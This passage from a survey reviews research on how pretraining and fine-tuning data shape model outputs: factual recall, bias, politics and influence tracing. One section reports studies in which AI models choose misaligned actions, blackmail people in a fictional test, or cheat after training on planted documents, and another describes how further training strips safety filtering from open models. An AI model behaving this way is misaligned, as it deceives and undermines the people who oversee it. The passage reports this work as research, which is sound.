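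The correction for missed pages doesn't explain the large gap between the two estimates for all English pages, because it raises Pew's 10% to only about 13%. Both teams used the same detector but evidently applied it differently, since it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022 in one study and about 1% of English pages from before ChatGPT in the other. Visokay and colleagues also left out pages with little text. Their statistical margin of about one percentage point therefore understates the real uncertainty.

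The share of AI text in a training corpus may differ from the share in the crawl it came from, because developers filter what they collect. Visokay and colleagues estimate that AI text appears on 29.5% of .com pages but only about 6% of .edu and .gov pages, and that it is least common on the sites with the most important links. Favouring established sites would therefore reduce the share of AI text. But filters like DCLM's and Olmo 3's favour pages that resemble chatbot answers, so they may well increase it.

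Training on machine-written web text is more likely to make a model bland than inaccurate. Dolezal and colleagues found evidence that AI text makes the web more cheerful and less varied in meaning, but no significant evidence that it makes the web less accurate.

### Machine translation and small languages

Machine-written text was already common on the web before chatbots, as automatic translations. In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (2024), Thompson and colleagues examined 6.4 billion sentences from a collection built by matching translations across the web. They found that 57.1% had versions in at least three languages. Translations into many languages were usually worse than those into one or two, which suggests that programs had produced most of them. The 57.1% figure covers only sentences that matched a translation, though it is often misquoted as a share of the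 whole web.

Machine-translated text causes the most problems in small languages. When a publisher translates a website into 100 languages to earn advertising money, the new pages barely increase the amount of German or Spanish text, but they may outnumber everything that speakers of a small language have written online. Translation programs make frequent mistakes in such a language because they have had little text to learn from, and these mistakes become a large part of the next model's training data. This is close to the conditions for model collapse, since there is little human text to correct the errors.

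Some editions of Wikipedia also contain a lot of machine-written text. In 2025, volunteers for the editions in four African languages told MIT Technology Review that they estimated 40% to 60% of the articles were uncorrected machine translations. Removing these translations should help, since machine-translated pages gave one of the lowest scores in the English experiments on different kinds of web text. For a small language, though, a strict filter may leave too little text to train on.

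## Matching word counts in the data to what models say

When a model's training corpus is public, researchers can compare word counts in the corpus with the model's answers. This requires no retraining, so it works even on models too large for most universities to train.

### Counting words that appear together

Two words co-occur when they appear near each other, which can mean in the same document or within a set number of words. Raw co-occurrence counts favour common words, because a word like "London" turns up alongside almost everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing how often two words appear together with how often they would do so by chance:

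PMI(x, y) = ln [ p(x, y) ÷ (p(x) × p(y)) ]

Here p(x) is the share of documents that contain x, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. PMI is 0 if the words appear together as often as they would by chance, positive if more often, and negative if less often.

Suppose a corpus has a million documents, of which 10,000 mention Canada.

| City | Documents with the city | Documents with the city and Canada | Expected by chance | PMI |
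|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | 50,000 | 700 | 500 | 0.34 |
| Toronto | 4,000 | 600 | 40 | 2.71 |
| Ottawa | 500 | 200 | 5 | 3.69 |

London is the city most closely tied to Canada by raw count, while Ottawa, the capital, ranks first by PMI. But PMI overrates rare words. A misspelt city name that occurs only once, in a document that mentions Canada, has a PMI of 4.61, higher than Ottawa's. Neither measure shows how two words are related, so a page about a flight from Ottawa counts as much as one about Canada's government.

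### Facts that a corpus seldom mentions

Some names appear far more often than others in a corpus. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counts mentions of 215 countries and territories in OLMo 2's training data. A few, such as the United States and France, appear very often, while the vast majority appear far less. Researchers call the many rarely mentioned people, places and events the long tail.

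The best-known study of how this affects answers is *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, by Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022). They ran a program over several corpora, including C4 and the Pile, to identify which person or place each name refers to. For a question such as where Dante was born, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They compared these counts with the accuracy of models trained on those corpora. The largest model, BLOOM, is an open model with 176 billion parameters. Its accuracy on a set of quiz questions rose from 25% when there were about 10 relevant documents to over 55% when there were about 10,000.

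A model did worse on the same questions after it was retrained without the relevant documents, which is evidence against the objection that questions about obscure facts are just harder. To test the same objection, Kandpal and colleagues looked at how well people did on a second set of questions. People scored highest on those with the fewest relevant documents, but this is weaker evidence because they had a text containing the answer in front of them.

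The counts were rough. In a sample of 300 documents that the program marked as relevant, 33% contained enough information to answer the question, another 27% contained some, and the rest contained none. Errors like these usually hide a correlation rather than create one, so the true link may be stronger than the measured one.

Switching to another corpus would fill few of the gaps. The researchers ranked the quiz questions by number of relevant documents in each of five corpora, and the rankings were very similar, with correlations from 0.87 to 0.97. Larger models knew more rare facts, but the gains were slow. Extending the trend, the researchers estimated that a model might need a quadrillion parameters to do well on the rarest questions. That is far larger than any model they tested, so the estimate is best read as a measure of how slowly size helped in 2022.

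Tests on newer open models support the basic finding. *LMEnt* (2025) found that the number of training passages mentioning both the subject and the answer predicted whether a model would answer correctly better than the number of people viewing the subject's Wikipedia page. The study also tracked which facts a model knew at different points in training. Frequent facts were more likely to be learned between one point and the next. They were also more likely to be forgotten, perhaps because a model can only forget what it already knows.

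Whether a model can recall a fact also depends on the name in the question. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked about 14,672 facts, varying the subject's name using Wikipedia's lists of alternative names. Pythia-12B, an EleutherAI model trained on the Pile, correctly identified David Guetta as a DJ but called him an actor when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. Sometimes the less official name worked better. The model gave José García Castro's sport as baseball, but correctly gave football when the question called him Pepillo II.

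All 13 models in the study, including OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, changed some answers when a subject was called by a different name. Changes in punctuation or accents had little effect, but using initials, such as "NYT" for *The New York Times*, often changed the answer. Accuracy was linked both to how often the name used appeared in the corpus and to how often the subject appeared under any name. Models therefore share some knowledge between names, so counting only one name can give a wrong estimate of what a model has learned.

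The link with frequency seems to weaken when the model has the relevant text in front of it. *MemoReason* (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model on 100 documents, with 12 questions about each. The researchers replaced the real names with invented ones and measured how far accuracy fell. If familiarity with the names were helping, accuracy should have fallen most on documents full of common names. The correlation was −0.10, and the margin of error included zero. An average over all the names in a document is a crude measure, so the test could have missed a real effect.

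### When a familiar word displaces the right one

A model that has learned which words often appear together can still choose the wrong word. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, studied this in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from EleutherAI. They asked it to complete short factual statements and counted how many documents in the Pile contained both the subject and each possible answer. Those counts are given in brackets.

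| Statement | Right answer | GPT-J's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tim Mitchell was born in | Detroit (19) | London (246) |
| Yutaka Abe died in | Kyoto (14) | Tokyo (43) |
| La Promesse was created in | Belgium (87) | France (3,420) |
| Bell Labs is owned by | Nokia (1,744) | Google (5,167) |

Kang and Choi also tried answering without a model. From the answers that fit each type of statement, they picked the one that appeared with the subject in the most documents. This method was right about 60% of the time, as often as GPT-J when it chose from the same options. A high score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a model knows how the subject and the answer are related.

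The examples in the table represent a minority of GPT-J's errors. The model preferred a word with a higher co-occurrence count than the right answer in 38% of its errors, and the other 62% need a different explanation. The share was 0% when the right answer had the strongest link to the subject and 95% when the link was weakest. Part of that increase is unavoidable, because when the right answer has a low count, many more words have higher counts.

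The correlation between counts and accuracy remained after the researchers fine-tuned the models on similar facts, and it also appeared in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI's corpora are secret, so for those two models the researchers used counts from the Pile as a stand-in. In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu argue that fine-tuning on a few texts often fails to teach new facts because models tend to learn which words appear together instead of the relation between them.

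Similar patterns appear outside factual questions. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) compares the verb tense that OLMo 2 uses for a given year with predictions based only on word counts from its training data. The model's choices were closer to those predictions than to a random baseline. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) formalises the mechanism for a model choosing between two candidates. If one candidate appears more often with the task in the training data, that frequency can outweigh evidence in the prompt for the other.

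Some of the false answers models give can be traced to their training data, but others can't. *HALoGEN* (2025) searched training collections for models' false statements. When models recommended software packages that don't exist, up to about 72% of the invented names appeared in the training data. When models made false claims involving two people, the two names rarely appeared in the same document, so the models had probably not copied the claim. When Llama models gave wrong answers about where people had studied, the correct answer was often in C4.

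*How does my language model understand clinical text?* (Jia, Sontag and Agrawal, 2025) found that models interpreted medical jargon better when it appeared more often in large corpora, but much of the jargon in doctors' notes was rare there. The study also found a fair number of documents supporting disputed medical claims, which models could then repeat.

Researchers have also tried to estimate word counts in the training data from the model itself. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025), they trained a program to estimate how often pairs such as "John Lennon" and "The Beatles" appear in the first OLMo model's corpus, using the model's internal numbers. The program worked about as well on GPT-J, without being trained on that model's counts. This method might one day help outsiders study a secret corpus, but it needs access to the model's internal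 numbers, which the leading commercial developers don't give.

### Arithmetic and common numbers

Accuracy at arithmetic should depend less on word frequency than recall of facts does, because the same method works for every number. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested this on GPT-J in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*. They asked it to multiply numbers below 100 by numbers up to 50, with two worked examples in the prompt, and counted how often each number occurs in the Pile. Accuracy differed by more than 20 percentage points between questions that began with 24 and those that began with 23.

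Overall, GPT-J got 35.9% of the multiplications right. Its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher for the most frequent tenth of numbers than for the least frequent tenth. The model was much better at addition, where the gap was 16.8 points. There was almost no gap for converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero. Even the rarest numbers in the test appeared millions of times in the corpus.

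Razeghi and colleagues argue that a model that could really reason would not show such gaps. But small and round numbers are both more common in text and easier to multiply, so difficulty could explain part of the pattern. GPT-J also had to answer immediately, whereas current models usually write out the steps first.

Nobody seems to have repeated the test on a recent open model. The closest newer study, *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025), found that models did not handle frequent numbers consistently better than rare ones. However, it tested models that turn text into lists of numbers for searching, not chatbots, and it estimated how often each number appears in text from the models' parameters instead of counting occurrences in a corpus.

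### Illness, gender and ethnicity

A model's social associations can match the proportions in its training corpus, exaggerate them or depart from them. If 70% of the nurses in a corpus are called "she", a model that uses "she" for 70% of nurses matches the corpus, one that uses it for 90% exaggerates the association, and one that uses it for 40% departs from it.

*Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024) compared three rankings of the groups most affected by each of 89 diseases. The first was based on how often a disease appeared in the Pile within 250 tokens of a word for a gender or an ethnic group. The second was based on the probability a model assigned to sentences such as "[Disease] patients are usually [group] in America". The third used American health statistics, which were good enough for only 15 of the diseases.

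In the Pile, white people were the ethnic group mentioned most often with 87 of the 89 diseases, and men were the top gender for 59. In the health statistics, Indigenous people often had the highest rates. The researchers compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, −1 when one reverses the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. Models trained only on the Pile scored near zero against the health statistics and usually somewhat higher against the Pile's own counts, especially for gender.

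The models' output also differed from the Pile in some ways. The models often ranked a different ethnic group first, and larger models matched the Pile's gender counts less closely than small ones did. Pacific Islanders came last in both rankings, but the models put Hispanic people second to last for almost every disease, whereas in the Pile Indigenous people were second to last for 86 of the 89 diseases.

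Part of the mismatch with reality arises because Chen and colleagues compared health statistics given as rates per 10,000 people with raw counts from the Pile. White people are the largest group in the United States, so they would be mentioned most often with most diseases even in a perfectly accurate corpus. The test sentence has the same problem, because "patients are usually white" can be true of a disease that is more common among Indigenous people. Dividing by how often each group appears overall, as PMI does, would have made the comparison fairer. The program also didn't distinguish between "white" describing a person and "white" describing a blood cell.

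Later training shifted the models' preferences without making them more accurate. In English, every fine-tuned version of Llama 2 70B that the researchers tested leaned more towards women and less towards Black people than the base model did. Preferences also varied by language, with Llama and Mistral models favouring women when the sentences were in Chinese and men when they were in French. Across all the publicly available models in the study, tau against the health statistics never rose above 0.35.

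A related study, *Seeds of Stereotypes* (2024), compares mentions of race and gender near disease names in online text with GPT-4's output. Since nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4 was trained on, a match would show only that its output resembles the web text the researchers chose.

### Jobs and gender, from base model to chatbot

Ai2 published the text and a copy of the model for each stage of Olmo 3's training, so researchers can look more closely at when a model's output stops matching its training data. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) asked the base model and three later versions to write short life stories about workers in 15 occupations. For 9,600 of the stories, the prompt gave the person's job and education but not their gender. A second model then classified each story as being about a man or a woman.

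Each stage of fine-tuning made female characters more likely. Compared with the base model, the odds that a character was a woman were 2.31 times as high after training on example conversations, 2.77 times after preference training and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. If the base model wrote about women half the time for a given job, the model would do so 70%, 73% and 76% of the time after these stages. The finished model overrepresented women relative to American employment figures, except in the most heavily male jobs. It still wrote about men more often for some jobs than for others.

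The example conversations don't explain the change. Female words outnumbered male ones in them by only 7.7%, and most of the 15 occupations appeared mainly with men. If the model had copied these counts, it should have written about more men. Gadhia and colleagues contrast this with a 2026 study by Thaler and others, in which the first OLMo model exaggerated the links between gender and jobs in its pretraining corpus. Fine-tuning reduced the imbalance in that model, but the stereotypes remained.

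The first increase, from 1 to 2.31, is the least certain. A base model can't follow instructions, so the researchers had it continue the opening of a story, but asked the later versions to write one. Some of the increase may come from this difference in wording. Wording can't explain the two smaller increases that followed, because all the fine-tuned versions had the same prompt.

### Political leanings before and after fine-tuning

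Political opinions are harder to count than pronouns, since two texts can use the same words and take opposite sides. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, had language models read large random samples of several training collections and label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Another model labelled the documents' positions on eight issues, such as migration and social welfare. The researchers gave each collection a score for each issue:

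stance = (documents in favour − documents against) ÷ (documents in favour + documents against)

A collection with 300 documents in favour of a policy and 100 against has a stance of 0.5. To measure the models' own stances, the researchers used 239 statements from European voting guides, such as one calling for free childcare, and collected 2,160 answers to each. The last column of the table shows how closely each model's stances on the eight issues matched those of its training text, with 1 being a perfect match.

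| Training text | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio | Correlation with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 | 0.92 |
| Olmo 3, midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 | 0.91 |
| Olmo 3, example conversations | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 | 0.96 |
| Olmo 3, preference training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 | 0.93 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon 2) | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 | 0.88 |
| The Pile (Pythia) | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 | 0.66 |

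Every collection had more left-leaning than right-leaning documents, though over 90% of each was neutral. The true imbalance may be larger, because in a test on news articles the labelling models missed more left-leaning texts than right-leaning ones. The Olmo 3 base model already leaned in the same direction as the finished chatbot on all eight issues. Fine-tuning data had less political content than pretraining data, but that content was more one-sided.

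These correlations are high, but they rest on only eight issues, and the one for Pythia could be chance. They also can't show that a model took its views from its own corpus. The four pretraining corpora had an average correlation of 0.96 with one another on the eight issues, so a model trained on one would probably match the others nearly as well. Ceron and colleagues say that their results don't establish a cause. Separating the effect of the data from other things the models have in common would require a corpus with clearly different politics.

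Base models are also hard to survey because they often give inconsistent or invalid answers to direct questions, which makes their opinions look weak. Some of the apparent strengthening of Olmo 3's views during fine-tuning may therefore come from the model getting better at answering questions.

### Estimating the influence of one document

Counts describe broad patterns. To find which documents lie behind a particular answer, the exact method would be to remove one document, retrain the model, ask again, and repeat this for every document in the corpus. An influence function estimates the result from the finished model, by calculating how the answer would change if a document had counted slightly more in training:

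influence = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. L(x, θ) is the loss on document x, and ∇L is the direction of change in the parameters θ that raises that loss. Training moves them the opposite way, hence the minus sign. H measures how sharply the loss on the whole corpus curves as the parameters change, and multiplying by its inverse limits changes that would worsen the model's predictions on other text. f is the logarithm of the probability of the answer, and ∇f is how much f changes with each parameter.

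Suppose extra weight on a document would raise one parameter by 0.02, and each unit increase in that parameter adds 50 to f. The document's influence is 0.02 × 50 = 1, which makes the answer about 2.7 times as likely. A document with negative influence makes the answer less likely.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this to two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. The training data isn't public, but some of the researchers worked at Cohere. The team gave each model 40 factual and 40 simple mathematical questions, then ranked 5 million documents by their influence on each answer.

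| Result | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the 500 most influential documents | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematical questions with the answer there | two questions | none |
| Questions about the slope of a line with a method in the top 100 | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Different factual questions depended on different documents, which often contained the answer. Mathematical questions that used the same method tended to depend on the same documents, even though the numbers differed. Many of these documents showed how to do the calculation, as a formula or in code. On average, each document also had less influence on a mathematical answer than on a factual one. Stack Exchange pages were ten times as common among the most influential documents for mathematics as in the corpus as a whole.

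This seems to conflict with the finding that GPT-J multiplied common numbers best. But Ruis and colleagues chose only types of problem that their models solved at least 80% of the time, whereas GPT-J got most multiplications wrong. A model may rely on familiar numbers until it has learned a dependable method. The mathematics was also very simple, so the result may not carry over to harder kinds of reasoning.

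The scores are approximate. H would have more entries than any computer could store, so the researchers treated the network's layers as independent and left out parts of the network. They also ignored the effect of fine-tuning. In a separate check, they removed the highest-ranked documents from a fine-tuning set and retrained the 7-billion-parameter model. This lowered its accuracy more than removing random documents did, so the rankings contain information about causes.

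A bigger worry is that the 5 million documents hold only 2.5 billion tokens, a small sample of the corpus. The sample might have missed rare documents from which the models learned particular mathematical answers. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because the sample contained intermediate results for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, in documents that ranked outside the top 500. Ranking the whole corpus for one question would take about as much computing as pretraining the model.

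### Searching for exact matches

A quicker approach is to look for passages that the model's answer shares word for word with its training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that Ai2 offers for doing this with its own chatbots. The tool searches all 4.6 trillion tokens of a model's training text, including the fine-tuning data, in about 4.5 seconds per answer.

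The tool is fast because it uses an index that lists every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that follows it. Looking up a phrase is like finding a word in a dictionary. Each comparison halves the remaining list, so about 42 comparisons are enough for 4.6 trillion positions. The tool finds the longest matches between the answer and the corpus and keeps those least likely to arise by chance, about 23 for an answer of 450 tokens. It retrieves up to ten documents for each match and ranks them by how many distinctive words they share with the question and the answer.

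In one example, a model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, and the tool found web pages with the same words. In another, a model solved a math competition problem, and one line of its calculation was already in the fine-tuning data. Many matches are less informative. GPT-4o rated the documents' relevance from 0 to 3, and the first document shown for each answer averaged 1.82.

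Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat a matching document as the cause of an answer, or even as support for it. A model may have learned a common phrase from thousands of pages, but the tool shows at most ten. It may also have learned a fact from a page that words it differently, and an exact search can't find that page. Some of the influential documents in the Cohere study, for example, were in Spanish or Portuguese and contained the answer to a question asked in English.

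Small changes are enough to hide a source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a test in which researchers renamed the variables in code snippets and then tried to trace the snippets to their source. OLMoTrace did better than another method on snippets of 7 tokens, which seldom contained a renamed variable. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, its score for ranking the true source highly was 30 to 45 percentage points lower than the other method's, because each new name broke the match into short fragments that many other programs also contain.

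## Experiments that change what the data says about a subject

Olmo 3's political leanings match those of its training text, but this doesn't prove that the text caused the model's leanings. A more direct test is to change the training text on one subject, leave the rest alone, and see whether the model's answers on that subject change.

### Left-leaning and right-leaning text

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, ran this test for politics on two early models: RoBERTa, which fills in missing words, and GPT-2, which continues a text. They trained copies of each model further on six collections of similar size: left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news, and Reddit posts from left-leaning, non-political and right-leaning forums. They first used a classifier to remove hate speech so they could study the effect of ordinary partisan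 writing.

The researchers then recorded whether each model agreed with the 62 statements of the Political Compass, an online questionnaire that places people on a social scale from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative) and an economic scale from −10 (left) to 10 (right). The models' scores generally moved towards the political leaning of the text they were trained on. RoBERTa's score on the social scale went from 2.97 to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit posts, but most shifts were much smaller. On average, Reddit posts moved RoBERTa by 1.60 points on the social scale and 0.61 on the economic one, and news moved it by 0.64 and 0.90. Training for longer, or on more of the same text, didn't push the model towards either extreme.

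To test whether such shifts have practical effects, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the RoBERTa models to detect hate speech and false news. The table gives the models' scores out of 100 for detecting hate speech against four groups and false news from all sources.

| Extra training text | Against Black people | Against LGBTQ+ people | Against Christians | Against men | False news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
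| Left-leaning news | 89.9 | 90.2 | 87.8 | 85.6 | 88.6 |
| Left-leaning Reddit | 89.8 | 90.0 | 87.7 | 86.2 | 87.8 |
| Right-leaning news | 88.8 | 88.9 | 89.6 | 86.9 | 86.5 |
| Right-leaning Reddit | 88.0 | 88.4 | 87.7 | 83.7 | 86.0 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that left-leaning models are better at spotting hate speech against minorities and right-leaning models at spotting it against dominant groups. The left-leaning models did score higher for the two minorities in the table, by one or two points. The evidence for the claim about dominant groups is weaker, since the model trained on right-leaning Reddit posts was the worst of the four at detecting hate speech against men. When checking for false news, models were stricter towards outlets from the other political side. Left-leaning models missed more errors from CNN and *The New York Times* than right-leaning ones did. Combining the models'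 judgements gave a score of 90.9 for false news, higher than any single model's.

The experiment is good evidence that partisan text can shift a model's politics, even when the text isn't hateful. It is a poor guide to the size of the effect in a current chatbot. The partisan text came last in pretraining, so no later text diluted it, and neither model had been fine-tuned into a chatbot. The questionnaire is also a crude measure that focuses on Western debates, as the researchers acknowledge.

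### Text about AI

Novels, films and safety research often describe AI systems that deceive people or seize power. Because developers tell a chatbot that it is an AI, it might behave like the AIs in its training text. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. Misalignment is behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers and users intend.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (*Alignment Pretraining*, 2026) tested the idea on models with 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on 500 billion tokens of web text and midtrained on 50 billion more. For one model, they removed most text about AI. For others, they added millions of news reports, research papers and film plots, written by language models, in which an AI behaves either badly or well. These made up about 1% of the training text. They trained two more models on such documents only in an extra final stage of a billion tokens,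 half of them synthetic, so these models trained on about a tenth as many.

The test consists of 4,174 dilemmas with two possible actions. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The synthetic documents describe situations like those in 2,671 of the dilemmas. The researchers based the other 1,503 on a textbook and wrote no synthetic documents for them. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action when given a prompt identifying it as an AI.

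| Text about AI | Matched questions, before fine-tuning | Textbook questions, before | Matched questions, after fine-tuning | Textbook questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7% | 39.6% | 41.0% | 38.8% |
| Most of it removed | 30.9% | 21.7% | 31.4% | 25.7% |
| Badly behaved AI added throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% | 19.1% |
| Badly behaved AI added at the end | 73.5% | 67.9% | 47.5% | 42.6% |
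| Well-behaved AI added throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 12.4% | 9.6% |
| Well-behaved AI added at the end | 0.9% | 0.6% | 14.4% | 13.5% |

Before fine-tuning, the models mostly behaved the way the text portrayed AI. Adding stories of well-behaved AI had a larger effect than removing text about AI, and adding documents at the end of training had a larger effect than spreading them throughout. After fine-tuning, the benefit of the good examples shrank but remained.

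Surprisingly, the model that saw bad examples throughout training ended up less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary web text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model familiar with bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it, which is also the explanation offered for the experiment with 4chan posts. When the bad examples came at the end of training, some of the harm remained after fine-tuning.

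The good examples probably look more useful here than they would be in a commercial chatbot. The safety part of the fine-tuning data dealt mainly with toxicity and misuse, not deception or power-seeking, and it lowered the ordinary model's rate of misaligned actions by less than four points. Ai2's finished 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, trained without any of these documents, chose the misaligned action in 13.6% of the matched questions, so better fine-tuning may achieve much the same. Adding the good examples also lowered the average score on seven tests of general ability from 49% to between 45% and 47%. The researchers could afford to train only one model per mixture, so they couldn't measure how much of that drop was due to chance.

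### Does later training override it?

The AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* made the main counterargument before these experiments. The group has a stake in the question because it publishes scenarios in which AI turns against people, and one of them, *AI 2027*, was a source for the test questions. The group argues that pretraining influences a chatbot's values less than later training does. Claude, for example, behaves like the helpful assistant Anthropic trained it to be, not like a robot from a film. The group also cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude cheated more on tasks after training on fake documents that described it as a cheat, but even simple later training aimed at its behaviour removed most of the effect.

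OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the documents from *Alignment Pretraining* on a model about the size of the reasoning model o4-mini. One version was midtrained on 340 million tokens about well-behaved AI, another on the same amount about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. All three then had reasoning training but no safety training. On the original questions, they still ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. In more realistic conversations, both versions trained on the documents did as well as or better than the third, and it mostly didn't matter which kind of AI the documents described. When the models carried out tasks on their own, their average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that either kind of document may draw a model's attention to the problem and help it learn from later training.

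In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained models on stories about well-behaved AI and on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. A large set of both reduced how often a model resorted to blackmail in a fictional test from 65% to 19%, and the researchers say such improvements lasted through reinforcement learning. In a related test, Claude misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a different name. This fits their view that a model falls back on what it learned about AIs in pretraining when a situation seems unlike its safety training.

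Stories alone had little effect in experiments by Tice and colleagues, so the content of the documents probably matters. Anthropic's documents explain the principles behind good behaviour and describe the character that fine-tuning will later reinforce, whereas OpenAI used fictional scenarios and left out safety training.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, measured how little fine-tuning it takes to override such documents. In their invented setting, a model choosing crews for trading voyages can either follow a charter of fairness rules or maximise profit. They midtrained a model with 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both aims led to the same choice. When the aims later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers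 replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time, though in conversation it still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

The documents did somewhat better at filling gaps in the fine-tuning. They raised compliance from 19% to 53% on two rules that were in the documents but in none of the fine-tuning examples. Baines and colleagues saw a smaller rise, from 26% to 37%, in a 27-billion-parameter model.

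These results are compatible. Text about AI seems to affect what a model does in situations that later training doesn't cover, but training on examples of a particular decision quickly outweighs the text's effect on that decision. The text keeps some influence because developers can't train a chatbot on every situation it will meet.

### Removing knowledge of dangerous biology

The model trained on ordinary web text in *Alignment Pretraining* came from an earlier experiment on removing a subject from training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to keep models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their strict filter discarded every document with at least two words from a list of technical terms, about 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of the midtraining ones. Much of the discarded text was harmless, and a more careful classifier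 cleared nearly half of the flagged midtraining documents.

The researchers measured the effect of filtering the training data with questions about harmless facts that tend to go with dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the standard test right, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, they also scored each answer separately without showing the model the list of options. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. Their scores for common sense, reading and exam subjects other than biology did not fall overall.

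The effect of filtering was also hard to reverse. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, and a few hundred steps are usually enough to undo safeguards that developers add after pretraining. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens about the missing subject, over ten times as much as the other safeguards O'Brien and colleagues tested could withstand. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly disabled circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text.

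Removing the documents doesn't stop a model from using the same facts when they are in its prompt. The filtered models answered well when given a passage containing the answer, so a filter alone offers little protection if a chatbot can search the web. Adding circuit breaking helped with this, but no combination of defences withstood further training when the model was also given such passages. Adding false versions of the removed texts to the training data brought no clear benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores.

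Specialised facts are well suited to filtering because they appear in relatively few documents and a model can't easily work them out from other text. Insults and stereotypes are harder to remove cleanly because they consist of ordinary words and occur in every kind of writing. Larger models might infer more from the biology text that remains after filtering, and an experiment at 6.9 billion parameters can't rule that out.

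### Models that stop at a date

Some developers remove a much larger body of knowledge by training only on text from before a certain date. Forecasting researchers want models that can't have read about the outcomes they are asked to predict, and other researchers want to study the thinking of an earlier period. Asking a current chatbot to pretend it is 1913 isn't enough, because its later knowledge still affects its answers (*Time Machine Experiments*, 2026).

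| Model | Text from | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | before 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion |
| Ranke-4B | before dates between 1913 and 1946 | 4 billion | 80 billion |
| Talkie | before 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion |

All three learned mainly from English text or large historical archives, but similar projects exist for other languages. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918. Even Talkie's corpus is less than a twentieth the size of Olmo 3's, so these models make many mistakes unrelated to the period their training text comes from.

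Keeping later knowledge out takes work at every stage. Talkie's developers avoided the newest character recognition programs, which can insert modern facts into an old page, and accepted the cruder errors of older ones. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe restricting the answers in TypewriterLM's fine-tuning examples to words from historical documents. They also built a test of 2,344 events to check what the model knows and whether it has learned anything from after its cutoff.

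A model trained to predict text from 1913 also learns the assumptions in that text. Many books and newspapers of the time treated European rule over other peoples as natural and women as unfit for public life, and next-token training doesn't teach the model that these views are wrong. The model will probably repeat them, along with medical and physical theories that have since been rejected, as confidently as it states facts that are still accepted.

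Those answers would be a poor survey of what people in 1913 thought. Most of the world's adults couldn't read, let alone publish. Editors, publishers and censors decided what reached print, and libraries later decided what to keep and scan. Talkie's sources include patents and court decisions, which record the language of inventors and judges. How often an opinion appears in the text is also a poor measure of how common it was, because an article that 50 newspapers reprinted may count 50 times and opinions that people voiced only at home are missing.

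Experiments with date-limited models are also less controlled than the others here. A corpus from 1913 differs from a modern one in its subjects, spelling, style and scanning errors as well as its opinions. If a model trained on it gives an odd answer, any of these could be the reason.

### A few planted documents

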